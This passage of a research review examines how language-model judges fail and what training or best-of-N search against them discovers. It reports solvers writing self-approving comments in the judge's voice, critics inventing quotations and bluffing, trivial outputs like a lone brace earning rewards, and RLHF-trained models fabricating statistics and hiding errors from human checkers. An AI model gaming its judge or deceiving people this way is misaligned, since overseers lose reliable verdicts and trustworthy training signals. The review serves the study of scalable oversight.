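| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 54% | −13.7 | −25 |

Qwen3-Next Thinking, a model trained to reason at length, has one of the worst belief-bias scores entirely because it was strict. It rejected more than half of the valid arguments and almost never accepted an invalid one. After a correction for its tendency to accept too many arguments, Gemma's answers lean towards believable conclusions by about 11 points. Without that correction, Gemma appears to have the reverse bias.

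Across all 14 models, the correction reduces the average bias from 10.8 points to about 4. The bias on ordinary syllogisms may be larger than that, because believability can't affect the nonsense ones.

### Models that reason at length

If belief bias comes from answering too quickly, as dual-process theories suggest, models that reason before answering should show less of it. *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 5,000 Japanese syllogisms that were valid but had conclusions people would find hard to believe. GPT-5-nano accepted 98.8% of them at its medium reasoning setting and 69.2% at its minimum. But Qwen3-32B accepted over 99% with its thinking mode on or off.

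Every argument in this test was valid, so a model that accepted everything would score 100%. The results show that reasoning can stop a model from rejecting a valid argument because of its conclusion. The test couldn't measure whether reasoning also stops a model from accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion seems true, which is the more worrying error in a judge.

The generated problems provide a little evidence about that. The published test results imply that o1-mini, an early reasoning model, produced only about two of the predicted fallacies, compared with about 110 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Mistral 7B, an old, weak model, produced only about six, so a low count can also mean that a model mostly makes other kinds of errors.

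In *DERELAB* (2026), models had to revise their conclusions as new evidence arrived. Confirmation bias, the tendency to keep an existing belief, was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and problem type. Turning on Qwen3-32B's thinking mode suppressed the bias.

Longer reasoning doesn't reliably reduce other biases, though. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models on business decisions that included irrelevant details, such as an arbitrary number that might sway an estimate. Models that reasoned more were no less affected by the details. Only the arbitrary numbers reliably influenced the models the way they influence people. Four of the other five kinds of detail tended to push the models in the opposite direction. These results are rough because the study used only five scenarios for each bias.

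Strong models may also be less human-like in everyday reasoning. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) compared 142 people with 46 models on short scenarios. In one, soup is on the table and someone turns on the stove. The soup should get colder, but people and models often answer that it gets warmer. People were right 71% of the time overall. The model whose errors best matched theirs, a mid-sized version of Gemma 4, was right 61% of the time.

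DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87%, and their answers were less like people's. This is partly inevitable, because a model that makes few errors can't share many with people. It is also consistent with the results of Richardson and colleagues, who measured the share of a model's errors that are human-like. A very accurate model could make only human-like errors and still match people poorly overall.

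When a second group of participants saw some of the problems again, they tended to repeat their mistakes and even justified them. The human errors therefore weren't just lapses of attention, so asking an overseer to look again may not help much.

### Drawing a bad conclusion and accepting one

A judge rarely has to work out what follows from a set of premises. It has to decide whether someone else's conclusion does. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica tested both by also asking the models directly whether each predicted conclusion followed. The numbers of fallacies out of 61 problems, worked out from the published percentages, were:

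| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Accepted when asked | 11 | 14 | 12 |
| Both produced and accepted | 6 | 8 | 11 |

GPT-4 rejected 10 of the 21 fallacies it had produced, and accepted only one that it hadn't produced. Some of this may be chance, since the models answered each question once. But the results suggest that a model's own reasoning errors help predict which bad arguments it might accept, and that it would accept fewer fallacies than it produces.

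Checking a conclusion may be easier because the judge only has to find one counterexample, such as the hand with an ace, a king and a jack. However, GPT-4 was not given a persuasive argument that there was a queen. Cai and colleagues found that model judges accept more wrong answers when a plausible explanation is added, so a fallacy with a fluent justification might fool them more often than these figures suggest. Models may also be inclined to agree, since *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) reports that they lean towards answering "yes" to questions in basic logic.

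Belief bias can help a judge, because one that uses what it knows about the world will usually be more accurate than one that considers only logical form. For example, "All mammals walk, whales are mammals, so whales walk" is valid, but a judge grading answers about whales should reject its conclusion. The bias does harm when the judge is supposed to check the reasoning itself. If it accepts a flawed proof because the conclusion is true, training on its verdicts will reinforce the flawed reasoning.

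Not every departure from strict logic is a mistake. If someone says "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50", people reasonably infer that they won't get the money if they don't mow it, although this doesn't strictly follow. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 25 models with people in four languages and found that some models follow the literal logic perfectly but miss inferences like this. Used as a judge, such a model could reject an argument that people are right to accept.

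## What training and search against model judges discover

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the misleading arguments or told a model which kind to write. A system rewarded for convincing a judge gets no such instructions. It tries many answers, and whatever the judge accepts becomes more common, so the resulting arguments reveal where that judge is weak. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) traces the problem to rewarding a change of belief without specifying how to bring it about.

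### Training with no opponent

Kenton and colleagues trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition mathematics problems. In the simplest version, training repeated three steps:

1. The solver reads a problem, reasons privately and writes a visible solution that ends in an answer.
2. The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the problem and the visible solution and votes eight times on whether the answer is right.
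3. Training rewards the solver with the share of favourable votes and leaves the judge unchanged.

The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy. On its own, the judge could solve about 67% of the test problems. The solver started slightly below that rate but soon surpassed the judge, so the experiment resembles a weaker supervisor checking a stronger system.

The solver's accuracy on new problems rose to a peak of 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. The solver had learned to write with great authority, rely on unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declare that a problem was flawed. It also wrote comments in the voice of the judge or a critic, approving its own work. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%.

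In one problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile in that order during the day, and the secretary types from the top of the pile whenever there is time. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for the remaining typing. The solver assumed letter 9 always arrives straight after lunch and answered 128. The right answer is 704, because letter 9 might arrive later in the afternoon, or the secretary might have typed it before lunch.

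After reaching 128, the solver added a review of its own solution. It wrote that "Bob can't find flaws", although Bob, the critic, took no part in this version, and it called the result an "easy win". The judge repeated the solver's steps, put letter 9 at the wrong end of the typing order without noticing, and voted for the solution.

The solver's instructions probably contributed to the impersonation, since they said that a critic called Bob would look for errors and that the solver had to convince a judge. Instructing the judge to ignore persuasive language didn't prevent the impersonation. As training went on, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

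A trick that works on a judge may also carry over to new problems more easily than a mathematical skill does. When Kenton and colleagues trained the solver on only a fifth of the problems, the gap between its rewards on training problems and on new problems widened. It widened much more when the rewards came from the answer key than when they came from the judge. They suggest that mathematical skills tend to be specific to certain questions, while a judge may have much the same weakness on all of them.

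Changing the format of the judge's task didn't help. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions made the solver exploit it faster. Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and its accuracy also fell faster after the peak.

### Adding a critic

In the debate version, a critic reads the solution and argues against it before the judge votes. The critic's reward is 1 minus the solver's, and the same model learns both roles. In early runs, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy collapsed. They then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized the critic for going over.

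| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge who also reads a short critique | 74.7% | Stays near the peak |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Levels off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The stability matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

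Debate helps because the critic can point out shortcuts the judge would otherwise accept. In one case, the solver found the minimum of an expression by assuming that a quantity could reach its lower bound. The critic objected that it couldn't, and the judge checked the objection and rejected the solution.

However, some of the stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for the debate runs, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Both changes would slow the learning of tricks as well as mathematics.

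The critic's own arguments were less encouraging. It was instructed to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely later. It learned to find real gaps in the reasoning, but also to quibble about wording, such as whether the numbers in a problem should be real or complex. The quibbles sometimes won a few of the eight votes, but rarely a majority. Kenton and colleagues also describe critiques in bold and capital letters insisting that the judge must reject a catastrophic flaw.

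They accept some dishonesty from the critic because they discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues for a client whether or not the client is guilty. Accepting some dishonesty makes sense if the aim is a better solver, but it is less reassuring for a person who reads the debate to decide what to believe.

### Weaker judges and bolder lies

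Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words, so it could rarely solve a problem itself. The critic then mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply restored much of the lost accuracy, although the replies used capital letters and accusations too.

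The stronger judge was harder to fool. When a critic claimed that a correct solution to a geometric sequence problem contradicted itself, that judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

Rewards shaped these arguments more than instructions did. When the researchers told the solver to give convincing wrong answers, it gradually stopped doing so and reached about the same accuracy as before, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win. A critic told to mislead the weakened judge kept inventing errors, which its reward favored.

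It was also hard to learn to convince the judge of the truth. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well, but when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. This is a warning for the debate proposal by Irving and colleagues, which depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute, though the judge's votes may just have been too noisy to learn from.

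Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with another 2026 experiment, in which training on debates made the solver more accurate while the critic increasingly exploited the judge. The critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emotional language, whether or not they were correct. When it had two turns, it agreed with the solution in the first and attacked it in the second, after the solver's only chance to reply. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, increasingly rejected correct solutions. The solver still improved, presumably because the judge was still more likely to accept a better solution. The experiment used one random seed and problems that were fairly easy for the models.

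Critics help only if the judge checks what they claim. Elasky and colleagues found that debate without any training improved verdicts in three of five pairs of models. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing right answers. The judge also checked the work less once it had seen a critic's argument, and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself.

### Which weakness training finds first

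A system trained against a judge won't necessarily find the judge's largest weakness first. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics against seven judges. The judges had the right answers, yet some of them accepted a response that was only an opening brace or the words "Thought process:".

Training can reinforce a trick only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates to get what they call exposure. With 256 responses in each training step, the expected number of rewards for a trick is

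$$256 \times p \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

where p is the share of responses that use the trick and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that trick. Suppose a model uses one trick in 3% of its responses and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. That trick earns about 4.6 rewards per step. A trick that appears in 1% of responses and succeeds 90% of the time earns only 2.3, so the model should exploit the first one sooner.

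In the main experiment, 12 training runs ended with the model exploiting the judge. The trick with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the trick the judge accepted most often came first in only six.

Two further runs compared a bare claim of authority ("After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct") with a promise that unspecified theorems would prove the answer. The judge accepted the promise 90% of the time and the claim 61%, but the model used the claim several times as often, and the claim came first in both runs. In one of them, the promise later became more common. Once most responses contain the same trick, a response gains an advantage only by using one that the judge accepts more often.

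The model exploited judges only on hard problems. The training method compares eight responses to the same problem, and on a hard one, a response that tricks the judge may be the only one that earns a reward. On easy problems, many of the other responses are right, so tricking the judge gains little.

Lyu and colleagues had to add the tricks to the model's earlier training examples. Without this, the model produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses and didn't learn to exploit the judge in 300 training steps.

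The experiments with planted arguments therefore show how often judges accept an argument, but not how often a model would produce it. Language models learn from human writing, which contains far more confident claims than stray braces. During training, a model might therefore learn to exploit a judge's human-like weaknesses first, even if the judge has larger and stranger ones. Lyu and colleagues didn't test this, since they controlled how often each trick appeared.

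### Wrong answers that need no rhetoric

Training can also discover arguments that contain no obvious tricks. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on grade-school mathematics problems. The model wrote four answers to each problem and judged them without seeing the right answer. Training made it more likely to produce the kind of answer it had accepted. Zhou also limited the model's reasoning, which kept its accuracy low.

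After two rounds, the judge passed 94% of answers, up from 72%, while the share that were right stayed at about 20%.

The gap between these two figures depends on how often the solver is right and on the judge's two kinds of error. Let a be the solver's accuracy, and let FNR, the false-negative rate, be the share of right answers that the judge rejects. The judge passes the right answers that it doesn't reject and the wrong answers that it mistakenly accepts:

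$$\text{pass rate} = a\,(1-\mathrm{FNR}) + (1-a)\,\mathrm{FPR}$$

Subtracting the solver's accuracy gives

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,\mathrm{FPR} - a\,\mathrm{FNR}$$

If the solver is right 20% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of wrong answers and rejects 4% of right ones, the judge passes about 91% of all answers. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the solver's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.90 − 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.712.

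The gap can never exceed 1 − a, the share of the solver's answers that are wrong, because those are the only answers the judge can wrongly accept. A solver that is right 90% of the time can therefore inflate its score by at most 10 points, even if the judge accepts every answer. When Zhou let the model reason at length, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap after training was only 0.09. Judges can be fooled most often on problems the solver often gets wrong, which is also where people most need reliable verdicts.

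The wrong answers that fooled the judge after training were shorter on average than those that had fooled it before. They were clearly laid out and contained arithmetic mistakes. Training had made wrong answers more convincing without flattery or claims of authority.

The plausible explanations that Cai and colleagues added to answers had a different effect, making judges more lenient with right and wrong answers alike. Zhou's judge accepted almost all the right answers before and after training, but far more of the wrong ones afterward. The published rates imply that its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d') fell from about 1.4 to 0.5, so a stricter standard would do little to fix the problem.

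The judge's approval seems to be the cause of the gap, which hardly changed when Zhou rewarded right answers instead and kept the rest of the training the same. But training doesn't always expose this weakness. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3-12B, the judge's pass rate rose substantially in only three of five runs. The answers in those three runs also became longer, so an error doesn't have to be short to be convincing.

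### Why other judges accept the same errors

Zhou showed the model's wrong answers to judges that were not used in the training. The table gives the share of wrong answers each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65% | 91% | +26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | +25 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | +20 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 76% | 92% | +15 |
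| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% | +9 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 44% | 55% | +11 |

The errors transferred to every judge. The other Qwen models were affected almost as much as the original judge, but Llama was affected only about a third as much. Gemma's rise in errors is harder to interpret because it already accepted three-quarters of the wrong answers.

Requiring three judges to agree helped surprisingly little. To explain this, Zhou assumes that each wrong answer has some degree of plausibility, s, and that every judge is more likely to accept answers with a higher s. If qᵢ(s) is the chance that judge i accepts such an answer, a panel that requires unanimity has a false-positive rate of

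$$\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{panel}} = \mathbb{E}_s\,[\,q_1(s)\,q_2(s)\,q_3(s)\,] \;\ge\; \mathrm{FPR}_1 \times \mathrm{FPR}_2 \times \mathrm{FPR}_3$$

The right side is the rate for judges who err independently. Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of these and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts half of all wrong answers. If they erred independently, all three would accept 12.5% of wrong answers, but they all accept 36.5% because they tend to fall for the same ones. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, all three accept 73%.

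Zhou's judges fit this pattern. Before training, the panel accepted 44% of wrong answers, while independent judges with the same individual rates would have accepted 24%. After training, the panel accepted 55%, and independent judges would have accepted 47%. Llama alone accepted 48% before training and 57% after, so adding the other two judges lowered the rate by only 4 points before training and 2 points after.

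The overlap may partly reflect the difficulty of the problems. If all three judges struggle with the same problems, they will tend to accept the same wrong answers even if the wording isn't especially convincing. In Zhou's model, plausibility includes both the difficulty of the problem and how convincing the wording is.

Training against the whole panel raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. A solver that has to satisfy several judges apparently finds errors that fool a wider range of judges.

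Cruder tricks may transfer less well. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes models that learned to exploit a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B, while training to imitate human conversation. They wrote very long replies, repeated recent messages word for word, reaffirmed details for no reason, and put several alternative replies in brackets. Filtering out some of these tricks and adding a reward based on length led to others. All of them worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model not used in the training.

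### Searching without training

Best-of-N selection also finds convincing errors, by picking the one a judge rates highest from the answers a model already produces. Zhou had a small Qwen model write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and then judge them. For a randomly chosen program, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the actual success rate was 20 percentage points. When Zhou kept the program the judge rated highest, the gap rose to 59 points, while the share of programs that worked barely changed, from 27% to 29%.

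Selecting the answers a judge prefers sometimes improves accuracy. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection to imitate debate training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, and a weaker Qwen model judged them. Choosing the solutions the judge preferred raised accuracy on visual puzzles by about 20 points but lowered it on programming problems. Showing the judge a critique of each program prevented that drop.

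Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of typical ones made almost no difference overall, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found that a critic that wasn't trained alongside the solver was no better than having no critic. The results may differ because a solver in training can learn over thousands of problems what a fixed critic misses, while best-of-N only selects from existing answers.

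Two critiques published by Arcadia Alignment show how a critique can succeed. Both concern a program that used a wrong formula for the average length of a random walk. The weaker critique covered several small cases, identified no error in them and left the judge 59% confident that the program worked. The judge's confidence fell to zero with the stronger critique, according to which the right value in one case was 4 and the program gave 6.

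The correct value is 5. The walk starts between two endpoints and has to visit both. It takes one step to reach the first and an average of four more to reach the second. The judge correctly decided that the program was wrong, but a precise, false number had persuaded it. It had to answer in one word, without reasoning, so it had little chance to check the number. A critic could use the same kind of argument against a correct program.

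### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's judge could solve 93% of the grade-school problems itself, so it accepted many errors that it should have been able to catch. When told to solve each problem before scoring the answer, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then made it write down its own answer first and accept the solver's only if the two matched. It then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, even though it could see the solver's answer throughout.

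A judge that works out its own answer independently and requires a match accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. The actual false-positive rate was 71.9%, about ten times that limit, so the judge can't have been working independently, regardless of its instructions.

Zhou concludes that seeing the solver's answer anchored the judge, but the judge may instead have failed to do the calculation. Its usual instructions asked for a score before an explanation. If that format applied here too, the judge had little chance to work anything out before giving its verdict. Requiring the judge to write its own answer would fix either problem.

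Zhou also used this kind of check as the reward during training, with the solver's answer hidden from the judge. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The solver didn't become more accurate, but it didn't learn to mislead the judge either.

The remedy works only if the judge can solve the problem. In the programming experiment, having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, because most of the smaller judge's solutions were wrong. The remedy is therefore less useful for overseeing systems more capable than the judge. It also requires answers that can be matched exactly, which rules out most essays, plans and research reports.

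Judges' limited ability to solve image questions may only partly explain why asking them to answer first helped only modestly. The judges in Cai and colleagues' study answered only 52% of the main set correctly, so they would have accepted many wrong answers even if they had worked independently. But on the easy questions, which they nearly always got right, an independent judge would accept at most 7% of wrong answers, and these judges accepted about 23% when the answers came with persuasive explanations.

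The judges were therefore failing to use an ability they had. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) also reports that judges preferred a more informative wrong answer, even on questions they often got right when asked directly. So weak solving ability is probably only part of the explanation. The instruction may also have been too weak, since it told judges to find their own answer but didn't require the verdict to match it. Requiring a match on the easy image questions would show how much this matters.

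### Which discoveries might work on people

None of these experiments measured whether the discovered arguments mislead people, so the last column of the table is inferred from how the texts read and from the earlier experiments on people.

| Form that emerged | Source | Might it mislead a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy working with a mistake in it | Zhou | Yes, if the reader doesn't redo the calculation |
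| Authoritative tone and skipped steps | Kenton and colleagues | Yes, if the reader lacks expertise |
| Invented quotations | Kenton and colleagues | Yes, if the reader doesn't check the original |
| A precise but false counterexample | Arcadia Alignment | Yes, if checking it takes work |
| Great length | Kenton and colleagues | Perhaps, if it looks like extra evidence |
| Bold type, capitals and alarm | Kenton and colleagues | Perhaps, but it may arouse suspicion |
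| Repeating recent messages word for word | *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* | Probably not |
| Writing the judge's approval into the answer | Kenton and colleagues | Probably not |
| A lone brace or "Thought process:" | Lyu and colleagues | No |

The forms in the first four rows can all mislead because checking them takes time. Someone who redoes the sum or looks up the quotation will catch the error, but a busy overseer may do neither.

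The last three forms seem to exploit how models process text, and an instruction to the grader hidden in an answer might do the same. A person who read "the judge is convinced" in a student's exam answer probably wouldn't be persuaded by it.

It is harder to tell whether length and emphasis would fool people. People disliked padding, but an AI critic's long list of invented objections would look more like the long forum replies that changed people's minds. Capital letters and talk of catastrophe might put people off, as open insults did, but a hurried overseer might take them as a sign of a serious fault.

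Better judges could change which tricks emerge. Lyu and colleagues tested two models released in 2026 and found that Qwen3.8-27B accepted hardly any of their tricks, while Qwen3.6-35B still accepted a lone brace on 85% of problems. If a judge rejects such texts, a solver can gain only from errors that look like good work, which a person would also have to check carefully.

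## Do arguments chosen to sway models also sway people?

In at least four studies, people saw text that researchers had optimized, by selection or training, against a model or an automatic stand-in for human judgment. The text influenced people in all four, but it is much less clear how much of that influence came from the optimization.

### Sentences picked to convince a model

The earliest of the four, *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019), used reading-comprehension exams in which each question had several plausible answers. A program received one answer to support, right or wrong. It tried every sentence in the exam passage and kept the one that most raised a question-answering model's confidence in that answer. The passages averaged about 18 sentences, so this was roughly best-of-18 selection.

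The main target was BERT, a language model that predates modern chatbots. A second program learned to predict which sentence would convince BERT, so it could choose sentences without first trying them on BERT.

People then saw the question, the possible answers and the one sentence the program had selected, but not the rest of the passage. The table shows how often they chose the answer that the sentence was meant to support. The questions came from RACE, a set of exams with four options per question.

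| How the sentence was chosen | Defended answer was right | Defended answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No sentence shown | 52.5% | 15.8% |
| Word overlap with the answer | 71.4% | 26.9% |
| Direct search on BERT | 68.4% | 28.4% |
| Prediction of BERT's reaction | 74.6% | 31.1% |
| Choice by a person | 75.1% | 30.4% |

A sentence chosen for its effect on BERT made people nearly twice as likely to pick a wrong answer. It worked about as well as one that another person had picked for the same purpose.

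People chose the answer the sentences supported more than twice as often when it was right as when it was wrong, but much of that gap existed before they read anything. The predicted sentences multiplied the odds that people chose a right answer by about 2.7 and a wrong answer by about 2.4, so they helped right answers only slightly more. The difference was larger on DREAM, a set of exams based on dialogues, where the same method multiplied the odds by about 4.5 for right answers and 1.4 for wrong ones.

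On RACE, the sentences that direct search found most convincing to BERT persuaded people less often than those chosen by a program that predicted BERT's reaction (38% against 42%, averaged over all answers). Perez and colleagues suggest that search sometimes finds sentences that exploit a quirk of the model. In a passage about the history of Yueyang Tower, search found sentences that made the model accept two wrong answers about the tower's former name, although neither sentence was evidence for the answer. The predicting program will tend to miss such quirks because they are hard to predict. The difference is small, though, and it didn't appear on DREAM.

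People tended to find a sentence convincing when BERT did, so most of the selected sentences probably didn't convince BERT only because of its quirks. But the experiment shows that BERT and people judge evidence similarly more than it shows that they share a weakness, because someone who has read only one sentence of a passage may be right to lean towards the answer it supports.

Perez and colleagues also had the programs compete by showing people the sentences selected for all the answers together, one per answer. People answered 66% to 73% of the RACE questions correctly, depending on how the sentences were selected, compared with 82% when they read the whole passage.

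### Arguments picked from sixteen candidates

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) applied best-of-N to model-written arguments. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges couldn't. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each speech. The same model, without access to the story, then picked the version most likely to persuade a judge. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story.

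Khan and colleagues collected 953 verdicts on 47 questions from 21 trained human judges. In consultancy, the consultant defended the right answer in about half the cases and the wrong one in the rest.

| Judge | Question alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

When shown one-sided arguments selected to persuade GPT-4-Turbo, the model did little better than a coin toss, while people were right 78% of the time. We would expect this if what persuades the model only partly carries over to people. However, people also did better than the model at judging debates and at answering without help, so they may just have been better judges.

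A second clue comes from Khan and colleagues, who used the Elo system from chess to rate debaters by how often they won before model judges. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 was rated 141, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 was rated 79, and GPT-3.5 with best-of-16 was rated −60. These ratings imply that GPT-4-Turbo would beat Claude 59% of the time and Claude would beat GPT-3.5 69% of the time.

People also found GPT-4-Turbo the most persuasive, but they found Claude and GPT-3.5 about equally persuasive, despite the larger gap between those two models' ratings. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and models differ in what persuades them.

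The three debaters differ in much more than the amount of selection applied to their arguments. Khan and colleagues varied that amount in earlier trials with people, but they also changed the questions, instructions or models. So the results can't show how much more persuasive best-of-16 selection made GPT-4-Turbo's arguments to people.

### Why persuasion helped in debate and hurt in consultancy

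More persuasive debaters made model judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. In a debate, both sides benefit from selection, so the judge's accuracy depends on which side benefits more. If R is a debater's rating when defending right answers and W is its rating when defending wrong ones, the chance that the right answer wins is

$$P(\text{right answer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R-W)/400}}$$

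Suppose R starts 100 points above W, which gives 64% accuracy. If selection adds 150 points to R and 100 to W, the gap grows to 150 points and accuracy rises to 70%, even though the arguments for wrong answers also become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues found that the gap was wider for more persuasive debaters.

The side arguing for the correct answer probably gains more because it has better evidence to find. Debaters with best-of-N used more verified quotations, and a debater can quote whatever the opponent leaves out. In 67% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the side arguing for the correct answer had chosen its quotations poorly.

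A consultant has no opponent, so what matters is how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers:

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,a_R + (1 - a_W)\,]$$

Here a_R is the share of the consultant's right answers that the judge accepts, and a_W is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If selection raises a_R from 90% to 94% and a_W from 60% to 72%, accuracy falls from 65% to 61%. Khan and colleagues suggest that models already argue well for right answers, so selection has more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones.

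In 74% of the consultancies that people judged wrongly, they had been unable to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. The consultant quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided the ones that would have refuted it, which could easily mislead even someone who is good at spotting fallacies. Khan and colleagues attributed only 4% of the mistakes to an invalid inference by the judge.

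The benefit of debate depends on honest quotation. When GPT-4-Turbo judged debates without quotations, its accuracy fell because the side defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. The debaters also tended to concede when defending a wrong answer, a tendency Khan and colleagues reduced but may not have eliminated. If debaters were trained only to win, the side defending the right answer might have less of an advantage.

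Khan and colleagues measured the effect of increasing N only with model judges. Their human judges gave less accurate verdicts after debates between two copies of Claude 2.1, or two copies of GPT-3.5, than after debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo. This fits the same pattern, but GPT-4-Turbo may also have understood the stories better.

### Training on substitutes for human approval

Picking the best of 16 candidates is mild optimization compared with training, which can change how a model writes everything. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small models and measured how well people could judge their answers before and after training.

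A model based on Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One version got its reward from a preference model trained on human verdicts about similar arguments, and another from a preference model trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

The other model, based on DeepSeek-Coder, wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. The reward correlated with people's verdicts almost as strongly as one person's verdicts did with another's (0.59 and 0.63). But the reward came from tests rather than a model judge, so the programming result is evidence about optimizing for a crude check, not about persuading a model.

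Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and ten programming students had ten minutes to judge each program. They didn't know whether each answer or program came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | All verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
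| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of the models' answers that people approved rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points, in the order of the table, although the models barely became more accurate.

These figures also show whether people simply became more lenient. Let ΔE be the rise in people's error rate and ΔA the rise in their approval rate. If the share of right answers stays the same, then as shares of all answers,

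$$\Delta(\text{wrong but accepted}) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta E + \Delta A)$$

$$\Delta(\text{right but rejected}) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta E - \Delta A)$$

People seem to have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. For programming, they wrongly accepted about 14 more of every 100 programs and wrongly rejected about as many as before. If they had only become more lenient, they would have rejected fewer correct programs. For the first reading reward, they wrongly accepted about 11 more of every 100 answers and wrongly rejected about 5 more. These numbers are rough because the models' accuracy changed slightly.

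### What the trained models wrote

The reading model already invented evidence before training, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical. Training made the invented evidence more convincing. One question was whether redirecting money to open-access journals would improve publications or increase publishers' funds. The trained model chose the wrong answer, publishers' funds, and supported it with a long invented quotation full of figures, including a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the UK economy. A reader agreed because of the statistics. Even if the quotation had been real, it would not have supported the answer, because it was about national economies and not publishers' income.

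Wen and colleagues also found that the trained model picked misleading fragments from the passage, argued for one answer where the earlier model had argued for both, and hid its causal fallacies better. Readers had little time to check the arguments, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which takes most people at least nine minutes to read.

The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. People therefore relied on their own tests, and its wrong programs often passed all of them. In one case, its program passed only 27% of the official tests and the earlier model's program passed 58%, but people tended to catch the mistake in the earlier model's program because its structure was clear.

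Models trained against model judges by Kenton and colleagues and by Zhou also used some of these forms, including invented quotations and tidy work that hides a mistake. Wen and colleagues show that such forms can mislead people, at least those with only a few minutes to judge.

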